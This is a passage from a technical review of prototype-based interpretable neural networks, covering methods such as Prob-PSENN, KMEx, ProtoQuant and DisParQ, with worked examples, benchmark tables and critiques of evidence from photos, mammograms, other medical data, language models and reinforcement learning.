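On CIFAR-10 the prototypes are blurry again. With three prototypes per class, Gautam and colleagues found it hard to guess that the automobile prototypes depict cars. They present the blur as evidence that a prototype captures the true average of part of a class, which may be so. Using twenty prototypes per class, or giving the reconstruction error a larger weight, made the pictures sharper. Prototypes of celebrity portraits were also recognisable, with crisp hair and skin colours and blurred backgrounds. In that network, one of the 20 "male" prototypes lay among the images of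 women. They suggest that it helps with long-haired men, whom no other male prototype represents.

### Distributions over prototypes

In *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) give each class a normal distribution over possible prototypes, so they don't have to choose a number of prototypes. Five, for example, may be too many for the digit 1 and too few for the digit 4. To classify an image, their network, Prob-PSENN, draws one prototype per class, computes the squared distances from the image's code and applies softmax to the negative distances. It repeats this many times and averages the probabilities.

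Suppose a scrawled digit is at a squared distance of 1 from the first 4 that the network samples and 3 from the first 9. This gives the 4 a probability of 88%. If the second 4 and 9 are at squared distances of 2.5 and 2, the probability is 38%. The average is 63%, and the difference between the two probabilities shows the user that the explanation depends on which examples the network sampled.

The loss contains the classification and reconstruction errors, a VAE penalty, and a term that is low when each class's distribution assigns a high density to the codes of its images. Vadillo and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about an explanation:

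- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is high when an image is about equally close to the prototypes of two classes. The score is the overlap between the two distributions of distances.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is high when an image is far from every prototype. The score is the share of training images of the nearest class that are closer to that class's prototypes than the new image is.

In one example, the distances from a test digit to the sampled 4s and 9s overlap heavily, and the decoded samples include both 4s and 9s that resemble the test digit, so a user can see why the network is uncertain. When a network trained on digits received pictures of clothing or Japanese characters, its epistemic uncertainty was very high for nearly all of them.

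Accuracy was 99.4% on MNIST, 92.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 96.6% on K-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. A version with fixed prototypes and the same architecture came within 0.2 percentage points, so the distributions themselves neither cost nor gained much accuracy. Their benefit appears when the network may refuse to answer. Vadillo and colleagues rejected images with an epistemic score above 0.99:

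| Dataset | Images rejected | Accuracy on the rest | Errors of Li and colleagues' network on rejected images | Its errors on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0% | 99.9% | 23.7% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.2% | 95.6% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| K-MNIST | 11.2% | 99.5% | 51.0% | 4.4% |

The rejected images were also hard for a different network, which suggests that the score detects images that are difficult in general. If test images were as close to the prototypes as training images are, a threshold of 0.99 would reject about 1% of them. The actual rates are three to eleven times higher, so the scores need adjusting on new data before 0.99 can be interpreted as 99%.

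The distributions also don't capture all the uncertainty about the model. Training fits each one to the spread of its class, so its width mostly reflects variation in people's handwriting, and more data would not narrow it. Vadillo and colleagues plan a Bayesian version and would like to treat the encoder's weights as uncertain too. They found distributions in high-dimensional spaces hard to learn, so they used 20 or 40 dimensions.

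### KMEx

Every method so far trains the encoder together with the prototypes. KMEx, the K-Means Explainer in the 2023 paper by Gautam and colleagues, takes a finished network and leaves its encoder unchanged. It has two steps:

1. For each class, run k-means on the feature vectors of the training images. K-means assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The final centres are the prototypes.
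2. Discard the original classifier and give each new image the class of its nearest prototype.

For example, suppose a network computes two features per image, and there are four training images each of cats and dogs. With two prototypes per class, the best centres are:

| Class | Training images | Prototypes | Squared distance from a new image at (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 34 |
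| Cat | (6, 0), (6, 2) | (6, 1) | 10 |
| Dog | (3, 6), (3, 8) | (3, 7) | 13 |
| Dog | (9, 6), (9, 8) | (9, 7) | 25 |

The second cat prototype is nearest, so KMEx predicts "cat" and shows the training images closest to that centre, at (6, 0) and (6, 2). The original network may predict a different class. If its classifier predicts "dog" whenever the second feature exceeds 3.5, it classifies all eight training images correctly but classifies the new image as a dog.

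On seven datasets, KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original ResNet-34's. On CIFAR-10, it scored 85.3% and the original 85.6%. Networks with similar accuracy can still give different answers. These two would disagree on 29% of the CIFAR-10 images if they never misclassified the same one.

Gautam and colleagues also compared each model's maps of the pixels that influenced its predictions with the original network's maps. On CIFAR-10, the divergence was 0.12 for KMEx, 0.61 for ProtoVAE and 0.90 for ProtoPNet, where 0 means identical maps. KMEx was bound to have a low divergence because it keeps the original network's encoder, which performs most of the calculation.

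Gautam and colleagues call a prototype "ghosted" if it is never the closest one to any training image, since it appears in the explanation of the model but has little to do with the data. In ProtoPNet, 61% of the prototypes were ghosted on MNIST and 70% on the celebrity portraits. ProtoVAE had none on MNIST or CIFAR-10 but 64% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. KMEx had none on any dataset, because each of its prototypes is the average of a group of training images.

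Their diversity score measures how closely each prototype resembles the others, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). KMEx scored 0.000 on six datasets and 0.026 on the portraits, ProtoVAE scored about 0.014 on MNIST, and ProtoPNet scored between 0.12 and 0.72. Small differences are meaningless because the score uses each model's own similarity function. KMEx uses negative distances, so multiplying all its features by ten would improve its score without changing any predictions. With ProtoPNet's similarity function, 50 prototypes and ε = 0.0001, the score can't fall below about 0.013, however far apart the prototypes are.

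The portraits allow a more independent check, because they have labels for 40 attributes. Gautam and colleagues found the training image nearest to each prototype and counted the attributes these images covered. ProtoPNet's coverage stopped growing at 32 attributes once it had 12 prototypes. KMEx's coverage kept growing as prototypes were added, including when it was applied to the features of the other self-explaining networks.

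### Prototypes from earlier layers

KMEx compares whole images, so it doesn't show which part of a bird matched. Boubekki and Clemmensen extend it to patches and to earlier layers of the network. A ResNet-34 has four blocks of layers. Their version B4 uses the output of the last block, and B234 combines the last three. Both keep the network fixed and proceed as follows:

1. Enlarge the grids of features to the same size, rescale them and join them, so that each patch has one long feature vector.
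2. For each class, run k-means on the patches of its training images.
3. Assign each patch of a new image to the nearest prototype of any class.
4. Count the patches for each class and choose the class with the most.

If 20 of 49 patches are nearest to woodpecker prototypes and no other species has more than 15, the answer is "woodpecker". The assignments also form a map that divides the photograph into regions, each illustrated by training patches. Including earlier blocks makes the map finer, because those blocks have shrunk the image less. The accuracies on test images were:

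| Model | MNIST | STL-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-34 | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| B4 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| B234 | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4% | 72.7% | 66.4% |

Boubekki and Clemmensen say that the finer maps slightly reduce performance. The reduction is slight on MNIST, but on birds B234 loses 26 percentage points. They explain that earlier layers make the class signal less distinct. The voting rule probably contributes, since it counts a patch of sky as much as a patch of wing.

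### Explaining the network or its substitute

Boubekki and Clemmensen argue for computing prototypes after training. Concepts that people choose in advance may be biased or miss part of the data. Learning prototypes during training requires complicated alternating stages and may reduce accuracy. It also produces a different network from the ordinary classifier people wanted to understand, so insights from one "may not transfer seamlessly" to the other.

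The last argument also counts against KMEx. Gautam and colleagues write that the conversion produces "another model", which computes its predictions from prototypes that the original did not contain. In the cat and dog example, "nearest to this cat" correctly explains KMEx's answer but does not explain why the original network answered "dog". B234's accuracy on birds is 26.3 points below the original's, so the two give different answers for at least 26.3% of the test photographs.

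The objection matters only if people keep using the original network and consult the prototypes separately. They could instead use the converted model to make the decisions, and with KMEx they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Boubekki and Clemmensen keep one link to the original network by colouring each region according to how well its features align with the original classifier's weights. Neither method explains how the encoder computes its features.

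### ProtoQuant's codebook

KMEx clusters each class separately, so its prototypes multiply with the number of classes. ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, learns one list of vectors for all classes, called a codebook. This is vector quantisation, which replaces any feature vector with the most similar entry, or code, in a fixed list. If z is the feature vector of a patch and c is the code with the highest cosine similarity to it, training minimises the average of

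‖sg[z] − c‖²

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats z as fixed and moves only the code. Each code moves towards the average of the patches assigned to it. If only two patches are assigned to a code, with features (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.5), it moves towards (0.8, 0.4). This ties the codes to features that occur in the data, but more loosely than ProtoPNet's projection does. A code with no patches assigned to it stays where it started.

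During this first stage the backbone stays frozen and training uses no labels. In the second stage the codebook is frozen too, and only the weights between codes and classes change. Scoring works as in PIP-Net.

For the results on birds and cars, ProtoQuant's backbone is frozen only after being trained on the labels of the target dataset, as Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) point out in *DisParQ*. They tested ProtoQuant with and without this training, using DINOv2, a backbone trained on images without labels. Training it on the bird labels raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on ProtoQuant's codes from 80.1% to 89.1%, but lowered a score for how well the codes match single body parts from 44.0 to 16.3.

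ProtoQuant's matches are unusually stable. In the test by Sacha and colleagues that alters pixels outside the box, its accuracy on birds fell by 1.7 percentage points with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. Its purity, however, is about the same as ProtoPNet's (0.47 versus 0.46).

An explanation that lists only the ten codes with the largest weights for a species also leaves out much of what the bird network uses. The network has 3,000 codes and an accuracy of 87.8%, but accuracy dropped to 67.2% when Janusz and colleagues kept only those ten per species. Tuning the shortened network raised accuracy to 86.1%, which makes this version the better choice for anyone who intends to read the explanations.

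### DisParQ

Pardyl and colleagues wanted a codebook that describes an image completely. Their network, DisParQ, builds the description from a frozen DINOv2 in five steps:

1. It combines features from several layers of the backbone and enlarges the grid.
2. It compares every patch with 1,024 prototypes and selects the 16 that account for the largest share of the image.
3. It assigns each patch to exactly one of the 16, which divides the image into regions that don't overlap.
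4. For each region, it computes how the average features differ from the prototype and replaces the difference with entries from a codebook belonging to that concept. The result is an "attribute", which might record what type of wheel a wheel is.
5. A decoder receives only the concepts, their positions and their attributes, and predicts the vector with which DINOv2 summarises the whole image.

Suppose the prototype for wheels is (0.8, 0.6) and the features of the wheel in a photograph average (0.6, 0.8). The network stores the difference, (−0.2, 0.2), as codes. Without attributes, it would need a separate prototype for each type of wheel to distinguish them.

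The decoder is trained to predict a vector that points in the same direction as the true one. The first training stage learns the prototypes using unrounded differences, and the second freezes them and learns the attribute codebooks. Neither stage uses class labels, and DINOv2 stays frozen throughout. A linear classifier trained on the decoder's output then makes the predictions.

The table compares both codebook methods with their backbones alone:

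| Dataset | ProtoQuant, ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 alone | DisParQ | DINOv2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.9% | 80.9% | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| Birds | 82.5% | 84.5% | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Cars | 88.2% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Dog breeds | 88.0% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Flowers | 95.4% | 92.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

ProtoQuant lost less accuracy on ImageNet with two other backbones, 1.3 percentage points with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with a vision transformer. Earlier work on part-prototype networks mostly used small datasets, such as those of birds and cars, so the results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are the more important ones for both methods.

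DisParQ's accuracy depends heavily on the attributes. Without them, a linear classifier's accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points. The step from concepts to prediction is also harder to follow than in ProtoQuant, where a person can add up weighted scores. DisParQ's decoder is a small transformer that mixes all the regions, so Pardyl and colleagues estimate a concept's contribution by removing it, running the decoder again and measuring the drop in the class score. In their examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56% to 100% of these drops. This is an erasure test applied to parts, and it is less exact than calculating contributions from a weighted sum.

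### The study with 120 participants

Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 native English speakers online to compare DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, which finds overlapping concepts and names them from a list of words. The images came from the bird and car datasets and from PartImageNet, which has outlines of object parts. Each person answered 42 questions across two tasks, each covering seven prototypes from each network, and did not know which network a prototype came from. The researchers chose prototypes from among the four most important for randomly chosen test images.

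In the first task, participants saw the image patches that best matched a prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same visual feature. DisParQ's average rating was significantly higher than those of both other networks (p < 0.001). The advantage was clearest on birds. On cars it was significant only against CFM, and on PartImageNet participants gave all three networks similarly low ratings.

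In the second task, participants saw the same kind of patches beside a new image with four marked regions. They had to choose the region that the concept corresponds to, or "None of the above". The correct answer was the region where the network itself located the prototype. Guessing would succeed at most 25% of the time:

| Network | All images | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
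| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| DisParQ | 69.1% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

DisParQ's lead is significant in every comparison except the one with PIP-Net on birds. (The paper's main text gives CFM's overall result as 53%, but the detailed table gives 51.5%.) The second task is stronger evidence because it has a right answer and tests whether people can apply a concept to an image they haven't seen. The two tasks gave different results on PartImageNet, where people found DisParQ's prototypes no more consistent than the others but matched them correctly far more often.

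Some of DisParQ's lead may come from its regions, which never overlap and tend to follow the outlines of parts. A participant could also choose the right region by recognising a wing, without knowing whether its colour or its shape mattered. Neither question covered the attributes, which carry much of the information behind DisParQ's predictions.

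## Whether the gains hold on other tasks and data

Nearly all the results so far come from photographs, mostly of birds and cars. Of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, 42 concern images, four concern sequences and two concern text. Graphs, sound, video, image-text pairs and mixtures of data types have one paper each. Independent checks are also rare, since only three of the papers analyse existing networks, while 45 present methods and five are surveys.

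These counts depend on how Elhadri and colleagues chose the papers. They started with the 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept those that introduce, apply, evaluate or survey part-prototype networks. They accepted only 17 leading venues and excluded workshop papers and posters. When their database listed just a preprint of a paper, they looked for a published version only if the title contained "proto". The survey therefore misses networks for text or sensor data whose designers didn't cite ProtoPNet, and all papers in medical imaging journals. Le and colleagues, who define prototypes more broadly, found 234 studies on classifying medical images alone.

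An image prototype is easy to display as a patch of a photograph, but it is less clear what a part of a text or a sensor recording should be. Elhadri and colleagues mention a network whose prototypes combine several kinds of data over time and cannot be turned back into something a person could inspect.

### Three networks on four sets of photographs

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets, using 22 measures. All three networks have a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7-by-7 grid. Two of the datasets are the familiar bird and car datasets. The third, NICO, contains ten kinds of animals, and the researchers split it so that the backgrounds differ between training and test photographs. The fourth, Animals with Attributes, contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals, and the networks have to predict 49 visible attributes,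 such as stripes, instead of the animal's name.

The table shows average accuracy over four runs and the average number of active prototypes per photograph. A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net | Active prototypes: ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
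| Cars | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| NICO | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% | 16 | 3 | 71 |
| Attributes | 43.9% | 46.3% | 62.4% | 184 | 88 | 70 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on every dataset. ProtoPNet was more accurate than ProtoPool on some datasets and less accurate on others, but only its lead on birds was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The accuracies for attributes were low, presumably because a photograph counts as correct only if the network predicts all 49 attributes correctly. The F1 scores were between 91.7% and 94.5%.

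The ranking by explanation size is less stable. PIP-Net has the fewest active prototypes on birds, cars and attributes but by far the most on NICO, partly because it started with 2,048 prototypes there, while the other two started with 50 each. The count also ignores the final weights, so it includes prototypes that have no effect on the prediction.

The networks also differed in how much they relied on the background. On birds, ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped the background least and ProtoPool's overlapped it most. In the example images from NICO and Animals with Attributes, however, ProtoPool focused on the animals and PIP-Net more on the background. The researchers judged this by eye because neither dataset has outlines of the animals.

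All three networks had low consistency on birds, even PIP-Net, whose designers had reported high purity. Purity covers only a prototype's ten best-matching patches, while the consistency score covers the whole test set. The consistency formula may also explain the low scores. For each prototype, it averages the shares of photographs in which the highlighted box contains each labelled body part. If the average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always matches only the beak would score 1/15, or 7%, while one whose box covers half the bird would score much higher.

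ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were also 5 to 10% less accurate on birds and cars than in their original papers, and PIP-Net was about 8% less accurate. The researchers attribute PIP-Net's drop mainly to using a 7-by-7 grid instead of its usual 28-by-28 one. The comparison tests the designs under the same imperfect conditions, so it doesn't show how well each one can perform.

People's judgements can also vary with the data and the question. A picture can clearly show an object part without revealing which class the network uses it for. In the study by Davoodi and colleagues, participants found almost 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes understandable. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people the prototypes of ten ImageNet classes and asked them to name the class. The participants did poorly with ProtoTree because some of the prototypes on a class's path did not belong to that class, and those near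 the top of the tree were often too general.

### Mammograms

Medical images are a harder test than bird photos because the important detail may occupy a tiny part of the image, and mistakes can harm patients. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) tests the prototype networks ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++ on three sets of mammograms. BRAIxProtoPNet++ is a version of ProtoPNet that also learns from a second network, which processes the whole mammogram.

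For the CBIS-DDSM and CMMD datasets, the networks had to distinguish benign from malignant images. For VinDr-Mammo, they had to predict one of five levels of suspicion. The table shows the AUC in per cent. With two classes, this is the probability that the network gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. All four networks use the same type of backbone, ConvNeXt:

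| Network | CBIS-DDSM | VinDr-Mammo | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt without prototypes | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 79 | 81 | 86 |
| ProtoPNet | 77 | 79 | 83 |
| PIP-Net | 75 | 78 | 81 |

The prototype networks scored at most 5 percentage points below the ordinary network, and BRAIxProtoPNet++ even beat it on CMMD. PIP-Net was the most accurate of the three designs on all four sets of photographs but scored lowest on all three sets of mammograms, so its advantage did not carry over. The results don't show that it is clearly worse on mammograms, because it trailed ProtoPNet by only 1 or 2 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

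Pathak and colleagues then examined the prototypes on CBIS-DDSM, which has detailed labels for masses (lumps) and calcifications (calcium deposits). They counted a prototype as relevant if at least one of the ten training patches that best matched it contained the centre of a labelled abnormality.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 |
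| Share of prototypes that are relevant | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Purity of relevant prototypes (mass or calcification) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Share of 132 types of abnormality covered | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Share of relevant prototypes with the largest weight for the right class | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

About two-thirds of the prototypes failed even this lenient test of relevance. Some showed normal tissue, the chest muscle or the black background, but contributed to the prediction. With two classes, assigning prototypes at random would put about half in the right class, so ProtoPNet's 0.52 is hardly better than chance.

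With the same type of backbone, PIP-Net's purity was 0.93 on birds but only 0.31 on mammograms. The comparison is not quite fair, because labelled parts cover much of a bird, whereas an abnormality fills only a small area of a mammogram. But explanations of mammograms need prototypes that represent abnormalities, and most of PIP-Net's did not.

The prototypes were somewhat better at locating abnormalities than an ordinary network designed for mammograms. The ten strongest prototypes had an average overlap of 0.10 to 0.13 with the labelled area, compared with 0.05 for the six regions chosen by the ordinary network. But ten regions have more chances than six to hit the right place. The single strongest prototype overlapped by only 0.04 to 0.07.

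Pathak and colleagues conclude that the prototypes are not yet good enough. They did not ask radiologists to judge the prototypes, but suggest doing so in future work.

### Fractures, skin lesions and retinal scans

PIP-Net has had more encouraging results on bone X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In an example reproduced by Elhadri and colleagues, one of its prototypes matches the Weber B type of ankle fracture, and another matches the tip of the inner ankle bone.

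On the skin lesions, the explanations helped reveal a fault. Some photographs contain coloured patches next to the lesion. If these patches are more common in one class, a network can use them as a shortcut instead of features of the skin. According to Le and colleagues, Nauta and colleagues found prototypes for such artefacts and disabled them by setting their weights to zero. They also added artefacts to images and switched prototypes off to see how the predictions changed, which tests whether the predictions depend on the prototypes shown. A prototype with no medical meaning can therefore still be useful, provided someone notices it and can remove it.

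Finding shortcuts this way takes an expert's time. Le and colleagues propose an automatic check in which researchers add a known marker to the training images, then measure how often prototypes respond to it and how accurate the network is when the marker is absent. They note that this would show whether the network relies on the marker, but not whether its explanations are faithful or help clinicians.

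Part-prototypes also have a limitation on bone X-rays. A wing stripe may identify a warbler's species, but no small part of an X-ray appears only in healthy patients. For this reason, a version of PIP-Net described by Le and colleagues counts prototypes only as evidence of an abnormality. This change improved detection and required fewer prototypes.

PIP-Net's fine grid can also be a disadvantage. *PiPViT* (2025) reports that PIP-Net did well on public sets of retinal scans, but its performance dropped significantly on a harder set with varying degrees of disease, probably because each grid cell was too small to capture a whole affected region. On birds, a coarser grid seems to have made PIP-Net less accurate. The best grid size therefore depends on the size of the features that matter, so a design tuned on birds may need changes for medical images. The paper's own network uses attention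 to relate patches and did better on the larger lesions, but an ordinary network was still 3.1% better on average across the four datasets.

### Whether the explanations help clinicians

The strongest test of a medical explanation is whether clinicians make better decisions with it. In Le and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to November 2026, only two of the 26 studies that explain predictions through parts or cases tested the explanations with people. One of those tests had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert.

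In the other study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) adapted ProtoPNet to estimate gestational age from ultrasound images of the fetal head. The network divides the period from week 13 to week 42 into 13 intervals, and neighbouring intervals can share prototypes. After small weights are removed, the four prototypes shown to the user account for about 80% of the score on average.

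Ten sonographers first estimated the age by themselves, then with the network's prediction, and finally with its explanation as well. Le and colleagues report that the prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation did not significantly change the error. It made the sonographers more confident, but did not significantly change their trust in the network or how much they relied on it. Some did worse with the explanation than without it.

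With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. It still shows why researchers need to test predictions and explanations separately. If they had compared only the first and last stages, they might have attributed the whole improvement to prototypes.

Few medical networks are tested on unfamiliar data either. Four of the 26 studies report results on data from a source not used in training. The survey probably misses some evidence, because its main set of classification studies excludes those that apply an existing network to a new organ or dataset without changing the prototype method. The excluded studies might be the most likely to include clinicians, but they would have to be much better tested than the selected ones to change the overall conclusion.

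### Language models

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRISM, a language model that predicts each next token, or piece of text, from a small mixture of learned prototypes with nonnegative weights. During training, clustering terms tie each prototype to a group of similar training examples. To see why the model produced a word, a user can find the prototypes used to predict it and read the training examples near them.

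Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average accuracy on standard tasks was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary models, and sometimes higher. Adjusting the influence of prototypes raised accuracy by about 3 points in some cases. Suppressing selected prototypes removed unwanted behaviours without retraining the model or measurably reducing the quality of its text.

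Like an erasure test on images, the suppression result is evidence that the prototypes affect what the model does. It doesn't show whether readers can work out what a prototype means, such as whether a group of training passages shares a topic, a grammatical pattern or a style.

PRISM is also small for a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a much larger model, Steerling, which uses more than 100,000 concepts instead of prototypes.

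Other researchers use the word "prototype" differently. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces self-attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, with a module built around learned vectors called prototypes. Some of these vectors came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman". But the vectors collect information from the text and do not stand for particular training examples, so success with one kind of prototype is weak evidence about the other.

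### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as wavy lines. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022) presents a network that sorts these recordings into six patterns linked to seizures and brain injury. Each prototype is a recording from the training data that the user can compare with a new recording.

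Users classified the patterns better with the network's help than without it. This is one of the few cases in which a prototype network improved human performance on data other than photographs. But the network gave users both predictions and explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the gain, as they seem to have done in the ultrasound study. The acknowledgments name eight people who took part in the user study, so the result also needs confirmation in a larger group.

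### Tissue and graphs

In *ProteinPNet*, McConnell, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared their prototype network with graph networks on lung cancer tissue. A graph is a set of points and the connections between them, such as the cells in a tissue sample and the links between neighbouring cells. Their prototype network, also called ProteinPNet, treats the tissue as an image with 43 channels, each showing the amount of one protein. They compressed these to three channels to limit overfitting. Each prototype is a patch of real tissue, which the user sees marked on the sample it came from.

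McConnell and colleagues first tested ProteinPNet on artificial images of small graphs, each made of three connected points. They planted one distinctive graph in each of two classes, so they knew which patterns the network should find. It classified every image correctly, and in every run its prototypes located the planted graph of at least one class. In one run, the network represented the other class by empty space and used the absence of a graph as evidence. This test is more objective than judging a few attractive prototypes by eye, but the patterns were much simpler than real tissue.

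On 1,021 samples of real tissue, the network had to distinguish two types of lung cancer. Always choosing the more common type would give an accuracy of 60.5%. The other results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ProteinPNet | 80.7% |
| ProteinPNet with random patches as prototypes | 74.5% |
| Best graph network | 74.5% |
| ProteinPNet without information about cell types | 71.2% |

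Learned prototypes scored 6.2 points higher than random patches, so choosing good prototypes mattered. But random patches did as well as the best graph network. Much of ProteinPNet's accuracy therefore came from its backbone, a large network pretrained on photographs.

The prototypes also matched what was already known about the two cancers. Those for one type showed dense clumps of cells, and those for the other showed gland-like structures with more healthy cells among the tumour cells. McConnell and colleagues confirmed these differences by measuring the marked regions. However, they interpreted the prototypes by visual inspection and did not test whether other pathologists would interpret them the same way.

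### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn it a reward. Here, a prototype can be a situation that represents an action, such as a picture of a straight road for "accelerate". In an earlier design, PW-Nets, people selected these situations by hand. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that selects them automatically, which is useful when there are too many situations for people to examine.

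In the user study, which used a car-racing game, 25 people saw an agent without explanations and another 25 saw one with automatically selected prototypes. Participants rated these prototypes and human-selected ones about equally for acceleration, but slightly preferred the human-selected ones for the other actions. In earlier work cited by the paper, human-selected prototypes helped people predict when an agent would succeed or fail. Similar ratings do not guarantee that automatically selected prototypes help people predict this equally well.

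Human knowledge also helped in energy storage. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), an agent with human-designed prototypes earned more reward than one with learned prototypes. The human-designed prototypes were also more useful than k-means centres, which had worked well for classifying images.

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* adapts SENN to reinforcement learning. Simulated phones choose which base stations to use, and the 13 numbers each phone observes, such as signal strength, serve directly as the concepts. SENN's average reward was 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best standard rule. This shows that SENN's formula can work in another kind of task, but it doesn't test learned concepts or prototypes.

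The paper also reports that SENN's explanations closely matched those from a post hoc method that multiplies each input by its gradient. This is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. When the inputs are the concepts, SENN's stability penalty pushes each relevance score towards the gradient, so multiplying either by the input should give nearly the same result.

### Results by claim

The table compares the data behind each claim with other data researchers have tested it on. A dash means there is no result to compare.

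| Claim | Shown on | Also tested on | Accuracy | Automated explanation scores | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes cost little accuracy | Birds and cars | Mammograms | From 5 points lower to 2 points higher on mammograms | About a third of prototypes were relevant to an abnormality | No test with radiologists |
| PIP-Net improves on ProtoPNet | Birds and cars | Other animals, mammograms | Higher on animals, no higher on mammograms | Purity higher on birds (0.65 against 0.46), no higher on mammograms (0.31 against 0.37) | – |
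| ProtoTree's prototypes are understandable | Birds, cars and pets | Ten ImageNet classes | – | – | About 90% understandable in one study; 15 people struggled to name the class in another |
| Codebook prototypes keep the backbone's accuracy | Birds and cars | ImageNet | 0.2 to 3.0 points lower on ImageNet | – | With DisParQ, people found the right region in 65% of cases on birds and 73% on cars |
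| Class prototypes help SENN-like networks transfer between domains | Digits | Everyday objects and vehicles | 8.6 points higher on digits, from 0.5 lower to 1.6 higher elsewhere | Consistency rose on digits and objects | No test with people |
| People can remove faulty prototypes | Birds with added squares | Skin lesions | 0.5 points lower on birds, 0.6 higher on skin lesions | – | 31 people removed 81 prototypes each on average from the bird network |
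| Help from a prototype network improves people's decisions | Brain recordings | Fetal ultrasound | – | – | Better decisions in both cases, but no significant gain from the explanations in ultrasound |
| Prototypes find known patterns | Artificial tissue images | Lung cancer | 100% on artificial images, 80.7% on lung cancer | Planted pattern found for at least one class in every run | Only the researchers' own interpretation |
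| Language models can predict through prototypes | Text | – | At most 2.5 points below ordinary models | Suppressing prototypes removed unwanted behaviours | – |
| Automatic selection can replace human selection | Car racing | – | – | – | Similar ratings for one action, slightly lower for the others |
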